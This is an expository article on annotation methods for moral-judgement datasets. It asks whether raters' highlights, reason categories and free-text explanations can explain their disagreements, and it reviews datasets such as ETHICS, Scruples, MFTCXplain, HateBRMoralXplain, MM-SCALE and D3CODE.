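# Collecting raters' reasons alongside moral labels

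## What a moral label records and what a stated reason adds

A dataset of moral judgements pairs short descriptions of conduct with people's verdicts on them. Developers use these datasets to train language models and to test whether the models' moral answers match human ones. Each description is an *item*, the people who judge it are *raters* (many papers call them annotators), and the verdict kept in the dataset, such as "wrong", "not wrong" or a number on a scale, is the *moral label*. Some datasets also include a *rationale*, which is whatever a rater supplies in support of the label. A rationale takes one of three forms: a *highlight*, where the rater marks words in the item; a *reason category*, where the rater picks from a fixed list such as harm, promise-keeping or fairness; or a *free-text explanation* in the rater's own words.

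Raters often disagree about moral items, and their labels alone do not show why. Researchers collect rationales to find out, but their success depends on how much of a rater's thinking each form of rationale can record and on whether raters know why they judged as they did.

### From several judgements to one label

ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, is a fair example of how researchers make moral labels. For its section on everyday morality, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote pairs of short scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. Other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values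 from Language Models* (2026) reports the threshold as four out of five raters. The full dataset has over 130,000 examples, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately kept uncontroversial by avoiding moral dilemmas and topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

One standard way to get a single label per item is to discard contested items, but it is more common to keep them and record the majority's answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, describes such aggregation as the solution that most projects still adopt. In the related field of hate speech, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counted 48 datasets that use a simple majority rule, 27 that bring in extra raters and eight that settle disagreements in meetings.

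Plank points out that a majority vote makes sense when the question is whether an image contains a bird. Raters in the minority have probably made a mistake there, but on a moral item they may understand the question fully and still disagree. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that majority voting silences minority views on moral questions, and that a project can raise its agreement scores just by removing raters who disagree with the others.

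The alternative is to keep every rater's label. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus does this for 35,108 tweets, on which 23 trained raters marked the presence of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, five kinds of moral concern taken from moral foundations theory in psychology. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained two kinds of classifier to predict the individual labels in this corpus. One did not use the rater's identity and scored 62.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy that corrects for rare labels. The other also learned each rater's habits and scored 72.8, so a good part of the disagreement is regular enough for a program to learn. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic, reports that some competitions now test models in a similar way, by comparing the spread of labels a model predicts with the spread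 that raters produced.

Even a full set of labels doesn't explain why raters disagree. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that the usual reasoning is circular. Researchers treat wide disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the task's subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is real variation and how much is error. To avoid this, they need evidence besides the labels, and raters' rationales are the obvious candidate.

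### One item, five raters

In an invented example, five raters choose between "wrong" and "not wrong" for the following item and explain their choice: "A father secretly reads the messages on his daughter's phone because he fears that someone is grooming her." (Grooming means winning a child's trust to abuse her.)

| Rater | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Wrong | She's about sixteen. At that age her messages are her own business and he should have asked. A small child would be another matter. |
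| Bilal | Wrong | When she finds out she'll stop telling him things, and then she's in more danger than before. |
| Carmen | Wrong | Being afraid for her doesn't cancel her right to private messages. |
| Dina | Not wrong | I'm picturing a nine-year-old. Children that young don't get private messages. A teenager would, and he'd have to ask. |
| Emil | Not wrong | She has a right to some privacy, but keeping a predator away from her matters more. |

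The item enters the dataset as "wrong" under majority voting and drops out under the four-out-of-five rule. A dataset that keeps all the labels records a three-to-two split, but readers can't infer the raters' explanations from it.

Two raters can agree or disagree on the label and on the reason, which gives four combinations. Anna and Carmen both say the father acted wrongly, and both cite the girl's privacy. Anna and Bilal give the same label for different reasons, since Bilal is worried about the girl's safety and doesn't mention her privacy. Bilal and Dina differ in both label and reason. Anna and Dina both believe that a teenager is entitled to private messages and a small child is not, but they give different labels because they imagined girls of different ages.

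These combinations also occur in real data. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied raters who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the first sentence describes an author who starts out with some hunches, and the second claims that the hunches were unrealistic. Two raters gave nearly the same reason, that the text does not settle whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose "neither" and the other chose "contradicts". Two more raters also chose "contradicts", but they inferred that an author who writes on a subject and offers evidence probably has realistic hunches. The item shows that raters can choose different labels for nearly the same reason, and the same label for different reasons, but the task has no moral content, so it doesn't show how often this happens on moral items.

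### Five sources of disagreement

Anna and Dina disagree because of *assumed facts*. If the item gave the girl's age, they would choose the same label. Dataset makers try to limit this problem with instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a scenario contains everything relevant, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though the narrator might be a firefighter. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, told their raters to assume ordinary circumstances and add no hypothetical facts. Both rules work well for the firefighter, but neither helps with the daughter, because it is equally ordinary for a girl to be nine or sixteen. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind*, a manuscript under review, argue that liberals and conservatives fill such gaps with different assumptions about who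 is vulnerable to harm. If they are right, some apparent disagreements about political values are disagreements about facts that the item left out.

Carmen and Emil disagree about the *weight* of each principle, without any such misunderstanding. Both accept that the girl has a claim to privacy and that the danger counts, but they rank the two differently. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that duties regularly conflict and that a person then has to judge which one binds most strictly. Two people who accept the same duties can judge that differently.

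A disagreement about weight is different from a disagreement about *principle*. If Emil had written, "A child has no privacy from her own father," he would be rejecting a consideration that Carmen accepts, and changing the girl's age or the size of the danger would not make them agree.

Or suppose he had written, "He went behind her back and owes her an apology, but I keep the word 'wrong' for worse things." Here Emil agrees with Carmen about everything except how bad an act must be to count as "wrong", so their disagreement comes from the *threshold* for the label. In the everyday-morality task in ETHICS, raters judge whether the narrator *clearly* should not have acted as he did, so a rater with mild misgivings can reasonably answer no. The nearest evidence that thresholds differ comes from Ren and colleagues, who found that some raters consistently tended to mark moral concerns as absent.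 This evidence is suggestive at best. Two of their raters had similar tendencies on care but opposite ones on fairness, which does not fit a single personal threshold for all moral concerns. Such tendencies might just as well come from the raters' principles.

The last source is a *slip*. A rater who skipped the second half of the sentence might write, "Wrong, he's just being nosy." The item states the father's motive, so this explanation contradicts the text, whereas Anna's guess of sixteen fills a gap in it. Plank keeps the term "label variation" for plausible differences between raters and counts lapses of attention as errors. Explanations can reveal slips. For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected 1,415 explanations for 122 items of the same sentence-comparison kind. They found that six of the explanations, on three items,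 came from raters who had plainly misread the sentences. All six went with labels that differed from everyone else's on the item.

Statistics can do part of this sorting without any reasons. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as a sum:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here μ is the item's true label, β is the error that comes from the item's difficulty, ρ is the rater's standing tendency, and σ is momentary error. A second version of the model replaces the single true label with one for each rater. A slip belongs in σ, and a missing age mostly in β. But a high threshold and an unusual principle both look like a standing tendency of the rater, and the model has no term to distinguish them, though the rater's explanation might.

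### What fits into each form of rationale

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets with human explanations, few of them about morality. They say a good highlight should be compact and sufficient, so that someone who saw only the marked words would still reach the label. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, with no supporting evidence left unmarked. Highlights tie a reason to exact words, and a program can measure how far two raters' marks overlap. On the messages item, though, Anna, Bilal and Carmen could all mark "secretly reads the messages", and their three different explanations would look the same. Anna could not mark "sixteen", because the word is not in the item. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that marked evidence does not show how the evidence leads to the label. He also notes that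 some verdicts leave nothing to mark. Researchers who study personal attacks ask raters to highlight the attack, and a harmless comment has none. There is often nothing to mark for a verdict of "not wrong" either.

Reason categories are better at separating principles. Machidon and colleagues offered ten: harm, veracity, promissory fidelity (keeping promises), justice, reparation, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness. Anna and Carmen would presumably tick respectfulness and Bilal harm, and a researcher can count ticks across thousands of items. But categories lose information in three ways. First, ticks don't show how much weight a rater gave each principle, although the list descends from Ross's theory, which is mainly about weighing principles. If Carmen and Emil each ticked harm and respectfulness, their forms would be identical, however differently they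 weighed the two. Second, in the part of the study on everyday morality, raters chose principles only for actions they had judged wrong, so Dina and Emil would have left no reason. Third, the list limits which disagreements can appear. The rater who believes that a child has no privacy from her father is thinking of parental authority, which is missing from the ten principles. Authority is one of the five moral foundations, but those have no separate entry for keeping promises.

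Free text is the only form with room for all five sources, but it also takes the most work, since somebody has to read and sort the explanations. Machidon and colleagues collected short free-text explanations for two of the five parts of their study and left them out of the quantitative analysis. A more serious problem is that everyday explanations are, as Tan writes, necessarily incomplete, because nobody starts from axioms and lists each step. The invented raters above state their assumptions more fully than most people would. A real Anna might never notice that she had pictured a sixteen-year-old. If she wrote only "her messages are her own business" and Dina wrote only "it's a parent's job to check", a researcher would classify a disagreement about the girl's age as a disagreement about principle.

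### Two meanings of "post hoc"

Critics of rationales often call them "post hoc", and they use the phrase for two separate faults.

One fault is collecting explanations after the label is fixed, from people who may not have chosen it. In e-SNLI, a large and widely used dataset, workers explained labels that a majority had already settled. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, report that in most datasets with highlights, raters are given the "gold" label and asked to justify it. They warn that people often make mistakes when they explain other people's choices. If Emil were given the label "wrong" for the messages item, he could write a competent paragraph about privacy that revealed nothing about his own judgement. Such a paragraph is an *explanation collected afterwards*. Jakobsen and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, instead had each rater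 choose a label and then justify it. This produces a *joint explanation*, which comes from the same rater in the same sitting as the label.

The other fault is *rationalisation*, in which a rater constructs a reason to defend a judgement that the reason did not produce. Suppose that Emil, who has a daughter, sided with the father at once out of sympathy and thought of the argument about predators only when filling in the reason on the form. His explanation is joint but still a rationalisation. Conversely, if someone asked Anna for her reason a week later, she might correctly remember that the girl's age decided the matter for her. A dataset's documentation usually shows whether its explanations are joint, but it cannot establish whether they are rationalisations. Psychologists have found people's reports about their own mental processes unreliable often enough to make this a serious question.

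### When reasons show why raters disagree

Raters' reasons can explain a split in their labels only if the reasons differ where the labels differ and reflect what produced the judgements.

Reasons can differ even where labels agree, as Anna's and Bilal's do, so the condition that reasons differ where labels differ is about rates. If two raters who disagree on the label are no more likely to give different reasons than two raters who agree on it, the reasons contain no information about the split. This can easily happen when raters disagree over thresholds, because they can write the same sentence about a breach of trust and still choose different labels.

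Reasons can also match labels perfectly without explaining them. If a hundred raters judged the messages item, everyone who answered "wrong" might cite privacy and everyone who answered "not wrong" might cite safety. This pattern would appear if the two considerations had decided the verdicts, but also if each rater had reacted on instinct and then picked up the stock argument for that side. Conversely, all hundred might accurately report that they were thinking of the girl's safety, which would not explain why their labels differed.

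Researchers can check for differences by counting if the same raters supplied both the labels and the rationales. Counting cannot show what produced a judgement, so to learn that they have to change the supposed cause and see whether the label changes too, for instance by giving Anna the item again with the daughter's age stated as nine.

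## Datasets that pair moral judgements with reasons

To find out whether reasons differ where labels differ, a researcher needs items for which at least two people each gave a label and a reason, and the published data must show which reason goes with which label. Most moral datasets fail at least one of these requirements, usually because their makers wanted to teach language models everyday norms or to check whether a model attends to the same words as a person does. One good reason per item is enough for those aims.

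### Written norms and comment threads

For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues showed crowd workers about 104,000 everyday situations and asked them to write down the social rules that applied, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The workers wrote 292,000 of these "rules of thumb". Each rule contains a verdict ("rude") and the conduct it applies to, so the person who gave the verdict also supplied the norm. But the workers did not all answer the same question about the same act. In the case of the father who reads his daughter's messages, one worker might write that parents should keep their children safe, and another that it is wrong to read private messages. Both workers could accept both rules. Different rules for one situation therefore don't show that workers disagree, and the dataset has no verdicts on what the father did that could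 show whether they do.

*Moral Stories* (2021), by Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, starts with the reason, which is a norm from Social Chemistry 101. Writers composed a short story around the norm about a character with a goal, with a moral branch where the character follows the norm and an immoral branch where the character breaks it. The dataset has 12,000 of these stories. Because the norm determines each branch's label before the story is written, the labels can't reflect disagreement.

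*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collects real disputes from a section of Reddit where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with an abbreviation to blame the poster, the other party, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information, and they often argue for their verdict. The dataset contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgements, a median of eight per anecdote. In the development set, 54.4% of judgements blamed the other party and 29.8% blamed the poster.

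A program produced the labels by searching each direct reply for the abbreviations and adding up the results, so the labels leave out the commenters' arguments. In one anecdote, the author shuts the door on a salesperson after a quick "Sorry, not interested", and a friend calls this rude. Seven commenters blamed the salesperson and nobody blamed the author. The dataset contains only these vote counts, although some of the seven may have objected to uninvited sales calls and others may have agreed with the author that a fast refusal saves both sides time.

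Without the arguments, it is also hard to tell whether commenters were judging the same facts. People who post on the forum can edit their stories in response to comments. Lourie and colleagues recovered the original versions from a bot that preserves them, so that edits would not give away the verdict. A commenter who arrived after an edit may therefore have judged a story with details that the dataset lacks. This is another form of the problem of assumed facts, and a reader of the full comment might have spotted it.

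What Scruples does preserve is the size of each split, and Lourie and colleagues built a model to make use of it. An ordinary classifier gives one probability per verdict. If it gives "author in the wrong" a probability of 50%, it may be confident that readers will divide evenly, or it may expect near-unanimity without knowing in which direction. To separate the two, they treated the vote counts on anecdote *i* as draws from an unknown split:

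$$p_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha_i), \qquad Y_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(p_i, N_i)$$

Here *p* is the share of readers who would choose each verdict, *Y* is the set of recorded counts, and *N* is the number of judgements. The model predicts α. With two verdicts, α = (50, 50) means that readers almost certainly divide evenly, whereas α = (0.5, 0.5) means that most readers probably agree but could favour either verdict. The expected share is one half in both cases. Because the model trains on counts, it can learn which stories divide people but not the reasons they disagree.

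Scruples also contains 10,000 pairs of short actions from the anecdotes. For each pair, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the less ethical action but gave no reason. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to quieten a toddler in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Lourie and colleagues had first screened the workers with a program that scores people's reliability by how much they agree with others. This screening can also remove careful workers with unusual moral views.

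People agreed more on the pairs than on the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues estimated the best F1 score a program could reach if it knew how opinion divides on each item and always chose the most common verdict. This was 84.6 out of 100 for the pairs and 70.7 for the anecdotes. Part of the gap arises because the anecdotes have five possible verdicts and the pairs have two. The rest is probably because the anecdotes are longer, which gives readers more facts to weigh and more people to blame.

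Later projects reused much of this material. Commonsense NormBank, a large text collection, draws on Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, and has supplied scenarios for newer datasets. In these newer datasets, raters also give reasons in a more structured form than a written norm, which makes raters easier to compare.

### Moral labels with highlights

Until recently, researchers collected moral labels and highlights in separate projects. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has moral labels but no reasons. HateXplain has highlights for hate speech in 20,148 social media posts, but no moral categories. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) comb ​ines the two. Of its 3,000 tweets, 1,067 are in Portuguese, 704 in English, 621 in Italian and 608 in Persian. Nearly half contain hate speech.

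A rater first decided whether a tweet expressed any moral concern. If it did, the rater chose one to three of ten categories, starting with the most prominent. The categories are the virtue and vice of each moral foundation, such as care and harm, or loyalty and betrayal. For each chosen category, the rater highlighted the shortest stretch of text that conveyed it. The same rater supplied both the label and the highlight in one sitting, as in a joint explanation.

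However, these raters answer a different question from the one about the father. Their guide instructs them to judge whether the tweet's *author* is expressing a moral concern. One English tweet demands that EU citizens get the same rights as another group, and it is labelled "fairness". A rater who found the demand outrageous should still have chosen that label. When two raters choose different categories, they disagree about how to read the tweet, and each highlight supports the rater's reading rather than the rater's own moral verdict.

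Disagreement is also visible in only one of the four languages. Five graduate students did all the labelling, two for Portuguese and one for each of the others. Trager and colleagues measured how far the two Portuguese raters' highlights overlapped with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that both raters marked by the number that at least one of them marked:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

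They report an average of 0.631. Suppose that on the messages item Anna marked "secretly reads the messages" and Carmen marked "secretly reads". Their score would be 0.5, because they share two of the four marked words, although both noticed the same thing. An average of 0.631 could come from many small differences like this, or from a mixture of identical highlights and completely different ones.

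The overall figure of 0.631 does not match the separate averages that Trager and colleagues give for the highlights that went with a rater's first, second and third category, which are 0.590, 0.632 and 0.551. Every tweet with a second highlight also has a first, so no ordinary average of these three numbers comes to 0.631, and the overall figure was presumably calculated in another way. The two raters also discussed their disagreements before the final calculation. This cleared up some misunderstandings of the task and raised the scores, so the published overlap is higher than the one they reached independently. The figure is also an average for all the Portuguese tweets. To test whether reasons explain disagreement, someone would have to calculate the overlap separately for tweets on which the raters chose the same category and tweets on which they did not.

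Trager and colleagues used the dataset mainly to test two language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o Mini. Both detected hate speech fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 83.6 out of 100. On the moral categories the best score was 44.0 and most were below 35, even though an answer counted as correct if it matched any of the rater's categories. On Portuguese tweets, the overlap between the models' highlights and the human ones ranged from 0.099 to 0.339, well below the overlap between the two people. There is no such human comparison for English, Italian and Persian, where each label reflects one student's reading. When a model disagrees with a label in those languages, a second student might have disagreed with it too.

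### The same method with two raters throughout

HateBRMoralXplain applies this method to a larger set of texts, with two raters for every text. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, built it from 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, half of them offensive. The comments date from the second half of 2019 and come from the accounts of six politicians, balanced between left and right and between men and women. An earlier version of the dataset had highlights for the hate speech, and this one adds moral categories and a highlight for each.

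The rules are nearly the same as in MFTCXplain. A rater picks up to three categories in order of prominence, marks the smallest set of words that conveys each one, and avoids using the same words twice. The last rule makes raters find a separate phrase for each moral concern, which makes the data easier for a model to learn from but can distort a rater's reasons. One comment accuses somebody of celebrating the death of millions of Jews, and calls this stupid and disgusting. The published labels put the accusation under authority and subversion, "disgusting" under purity and degradation, and "stupid" under care and harm. Most people would probably connect the deaths of millions with harm more readily than they would the word "stupid". Perhaps the rater did too, but had already used the phrase about the deaths for another category.

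Highlights work badly when a comment's point isn't stated in its words. Vargas and colleagues found 235 offensive comments that were sarcastic or depended heavily on cultural knowledge. One is a joke that if somebody threw a work permit, nobody would be left, presumably because the people it targets would run from a job. A rater can mark "work permit", but no word in the comment expresses the insult, which is that these people are lazy. Anna had the same difficulty with the daughter's age.

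Both raters are women with postgraduate training, but they differ in politics (one is liberal, the other conservative), race (one is white, the other Black) and region of Brazil. Before they started, they answered a long survey about their politics, religion, income and sexual orientation, and completed standard questionnaires on moral values, personality and attitudes to social hierarchy. Vargas and colleagues release detailed information on each rater alongside the labels, so readers can link each highlight to a rater's profile. With only two raters, though, the profiles cannot explain much about why their labels differ. If the conservative rater marks "subversion" more often than the liberal one, the cause could be her politics, region, race or personal habits, because the two raters differ in all of these.

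Vargas and colleagues measure agreement between the two raters with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa is 0.811 for the raters' first categories, 0.671 for the second and 0.612 for the third. These scores are hard to interpret. The researchers used a version of kappa that treats a disagreement as smaller when the two answers are close together on a scale, as "good" and "very good" are. Harm, cheating and degradation do not lie on a scale, so the size of each disagreement depends on the arbitrary order in which the categories were numbered. The calculation also leaves out every case where one of the raters gave no label.

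The raters had no moral category in common on 306 of the 3,500 hateful comments (8.7%). This is a lenient test of agreement, since each rater could name three categories and a single match was enough. Some of the matches must also be due to chance, because harm, cheating and degradation account for most of the labels, and each appears on more than a third of the comments where the raters agreed on at least one category.

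Those 306 comments are useful for studying disagreement. If both raters marked the same words but gave them different categories, they noticed the same phrase and understood it differently. Each may have responded to a part of the comment that the other passed over if they marked different words. Researchers can count both patterns in the released data and compare them with the highlights on comments where the raters agreed. Vargas and colleagues instead used the first rater's highlights to train hate-speech classifiers.

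### Text, image or both

In a third kind of dataset, raters judge conduct for themselves and then report what evidence they used. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) paired 8,444 computer-generated images with 21,977 written scenarios, so most images are the setting for several possible actions. The settings come from Commonsense NormBank. For each scenario, three Mechanical Turk raters from the United States or the United Kingdom rated the action's moral acceptability from 1 to 5, then said whether the text, the image or both had mattered most.

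One image shows an overheated person in a public place in daylight, with a concerned older adult nearby. In one scenario, the person accepts an opened bottle of water from this stranger. Raters judged this neutral and said they had used both the text and the image, since the text alone sounds risky but the image is reassuring. In another scenario, somebody pressures a person to drink from an opened bottle, which raters judged unacceptable based on the text. Across the dataset, the majority of raters said they had relied on the image for 10,309 scenarios, both sources for 7,641 and the text for 4,027.

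An evidence source gives much less detail about a rater's reasoning than a highlight or a principle, but it helps researchers examine one cause of disagreement that the other forms capture poorly. A picture of the daughter would show roughly how old she is, so if Anna and Dina still disagreed, a researcher could rule out her age as the explanation. The evidence source might also show that one rater had ignored the picture. It would not distinguish Carmen from Emil, who could both answer "text".

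Raters agreed about as well on the evidence source as on the rating. Park and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, as 0.74 for ratings and 0.71 for sources. Individual raters still differed a good deal. For pairs of scenarios that shared an image, the researchers used two raters to decide which action was more acceptable, then checked whether the third rater ordered the two actions the same way. The third rater did so 71.8% of the time, with ties counted as half, and 79.9% of the time when the researchers excluded scenarios with widely spread ratings.

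The collection method may have reduced the variation slightly. While raters worked, a language model that could read images predicted a rating for each scenario. If a rater's answer differed from the prediction by a point or more, the software asked the rater to confirm the rating and check the evidence source. This happened for 5,284 scenarios, and raters changed their rating in 366 of them. The number is small, but the software questioned only raters who disagreed with the model.

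The main difficulty in using these data to study disagreement is that they don't link each rating to the evidence source that rater chose. Park and colleagues publish the mean of the three ratings, the majority answer for the evidence source, and the full count of votes for each source. Suppose that three raters give a scenario 2, 2 and 4, and that two of them chose "text" and one chose "image". The vote count doesn't show whether the third rater or one of the stricter raters relied on the picture, so we can't test whether the picture persuaded the third rater to be lenient.

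Raters also may not be able to report their evidence accurately. Park and colleagues compared the new ratings with the original labels in Commonsense NormBank, which people had given without seeing an image. If raters know what they relied on, the image should have changed the verdict mostly in scenarios marked "image" or "both". But verdicts became more lenient or more severe at broadly similar rates in all three groups. Park and colleagues conclude that the reported source and the change in verdict measure different things. The comparison is rough because different people gave the original labels, which alone would produce some changes in every group. It is still the only evidence from these datasets on whether stated reasons match what changed the judgement, and it does not suggest that they do.

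A cleaner test is to remove the image and ask for the rating again, as Park and colleagues did with seven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. They first had another model read each written justification and decide which evidence the verdict depended on. When the justification relied on the image, they replaced the image with a grey patch, and the rating moved by a point or more in only 31% to 44% of cases. When it relied on the text, replacing the text moved the rating in 49% to 66% of cases. The replacement itself may confuse a model, so these figures show only roughly what it relied on. The same experiment would be easy to run on people by showing some raters the scenarios without the images.

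### Where reasons can be compared

The table lists what each dataset offers for comparing two raters' reasons. Scruples and MFTCXplain have two rows each because their parts differ.

| Dataset | Items | Form of reason | Raters per item | Same person gave label and reason? | Can reasons be compared where raters disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 104,000 situations | Written norm | No common verdict | Yes, in one sentence | No |
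| Moral Stories | 12,000 stories | Norm given to the writer | No common verdict | No, the norm fixes the label | No |
| Scruples, anecdotes | 32,766 | Left out of the labels | Median of 8 | – | No |
| Scruples, action pairs | 10,000 | None | At least 5 | – | No |
| MFTCXplain, Portuguese | 1,067 tweets | Highlight for each moral category | 2 | Yes | Yes, about what the tweet expresses |
| MFTCXplain, other languages | 1,933 tweets | Highlight for each moral category | 1 | Yes | No |
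| HateBRMoralXplain | 7,000 comments | Highlight for each moral category | 2 | Yes | Yes, about what the comment expresses |
| MM-SCALE | 21,977 scenarios | Evidence source | 3 | Yes | Not from the vote counts alone |

Only two of the six datasets allow the comparison, and one of them, MFTCXplain, allows it for about a third of its tweets. Together they provide 8,067 short texts, all in Brazilian Portuguese and nearly all about politics, with two raters each. For every text, the raters classified someone else's moral concerns.

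None of the six datasets has several raters explain their verdicts on the same item in their own words. Jiang and colleagues' data and the VariErr NLI dataset include such explanations, but for comparisons of sentences. For moral judgements, the closest equivalent is the 500-item study by Machidon and colleagues, whose raters judged scenarios from ETHICS for themselves and chose the principles behind their verdicts.

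## What raters' backgrounds explain about disagreement

Asking raters once about their country, age or moral outlook takes less work than asking for a reason on every item. If these facts predicted raters' labels well, their reasons would explain little more of the disagreement.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the comments had received middling toxicity scores in an earlier dataset, which suggested that people would disagree about them. Most of the others mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Every comment received ratings from at least three people in each region.

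Afterwards the raters filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements. One is that everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard. Their answers gave each rater a score from 1 to 5 on care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The questionnaire measures general moral concerns, so it does not record why a rater gave a particular rating.

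In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion paper on the same data, Davani, Díaz and colleagues treat offensiveness as a moral judgement and compare ratings across the regions. On a scale that apparently started at zero, average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). The differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status.

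The study also partly tested whether people in different regions have different thresholds for the word "offensive". Half the raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive", and the other half relied on their own understanding. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among those who saw the definition, but still clear. Since the definition covered only the top of the scale, thresholds lower down could still have differed.

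Region nevertheless explains very little about how an individual rates. In Davani and colleagues' statistical model, stable differences between individuals account for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. The 39.5% corresponds to the rater's standing tendency, ρ, in the equation from Chew and colleagues. The remaining variance, about 57%, presumably comes from differences between the comments and from how individual raters responded to particular comments.

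Some of the disagreement also comes from how a text is written. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) used features such as length, emotional tone and irony to predict how much raters would disagree. The features explained about 18% of the variance in disagreement in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 10% in a similar Reddit corpus and 3% in a set of arguments labelled for human values. These datasets lack information about the raters, so the analysis cannot distinguish texts that are hard to read from texts that people with different values read differently.

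### How moral concerns could explain a regional gap

*Mediation analysis* estimates how much of a difference between groups passes through some third factor. Suppose that raters in region A find comments more offensive than raters in region B do. One possible explanation is that people in A are more concerned about emotional harm, and that people with this concern give higher ratings wherever they live. In the simplest version of the analysis, the part of the gap that passes through care is

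$$\text{mediated effect} = a \times b$$

where *a* is the difference between the two regions' average care scores, and *b* is the increase in rating that goes with one extra point of care among people from the same region. If A scored 0.3 points higher on care and each point added 0.1 to the rating, care would account for 0.03 points of the gap.

Davani and colleagues analyzed each of the six moral concerns separately and found significant mediated effects for care (−0.034) and purity (−0.007). The minus signs presumably reflect the direction in which the regions were compared. Both effects are small, and the widest gap between two regional averages is 0.39 points. Raters with higher care and purity scores tended to give higher ratings, most strongly in the Arab countries, but in the Sinosphere they tended to give lower ones. Davani and colleagues attribute this reversal to the Chinese data.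 When they excluded China, the effects grew to −0.043 for care and −0.015 for purity.

These figures explain the regional gap only if moral concerns influenced the ratings, and the design allows other explanations. Raters answered the questionnaire after reading 40 comments, many of them unpleasant, which may have affected their answers. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, and this habit alone would make care scores and offensiveness ratings rise together. When Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six clusters by their questionnaire answers, the raters in one cluster agreed strongly with statements of every kind. These raters may have broad moral concerns, or they may just tend to agree with questionnaire statements.

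### Individual concerns and national averages

To compare individuals with their countries, Davani and colleagues split each rater's care score into two parts:

$$\text{Care}_i = \text{Care}_c + \text{Care}_{i-c}$$

The first part is the average for the rater's country, *c*, and the second is the difference between rater *i*'s own score and that average. A rater who scored one point above the national average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Both effects were statistically significant, but those of the country averages were not. Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend mainly on individuals' moral values rather than on national norms.

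The coefficients do not fully support the conclusion that national norms matter less than individual concerns. The coefficient for a country's average care score is 0.27, almost twice the coefficient for an individual's care score, and both purity coefficients are 0.05. The country effects are hard to estimate because the study has thousands of raters but only 21 countries. The study is therefore good evidence that individual concerns are related to ratings, but it does not establish that they matter more than national norms.

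The 39.5% of variance between individuals includes every stable difference between raters, not just differences in their moral values. Care explains little of it, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The standard deviations given for regional ratings run from about 1.2 to 1.5, so the total variance is near 1.8 and the variance between individuals is about 0.7. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, which is wide on a scale from 1 to 5, care would contribute only 0.14², or about 0.02, to the variance between individuals, or around 3% of it.

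Raters with similar moral outlooks agreed more with one another than with outsiders in some groups but not in others. Davani and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with one another than with outsiders. The ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.36 for the eight regions and from 0.75 to 1.46 for the six moral clusters. The cluster with the highest ratio scored low on concern for purity and moderately on everything else. The cluster that agreed least with the questionnaire's statements agreed less with one another than with outsiders. Even in the most like-minded cluster, agreement was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect.

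### Profiles and identifiers

Another way to measure what raters' backgrounds explain is to give a model information about the raters. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters on 21,632 texts. The raters, all from the United States, judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of a text, or the safety of a chatbot conversation.

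The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, to predict each rater's label. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both. They repeated each experiment 30 times and tested the models separately on new texts judged by raters from the training data and on raters whose labels were not in that data.

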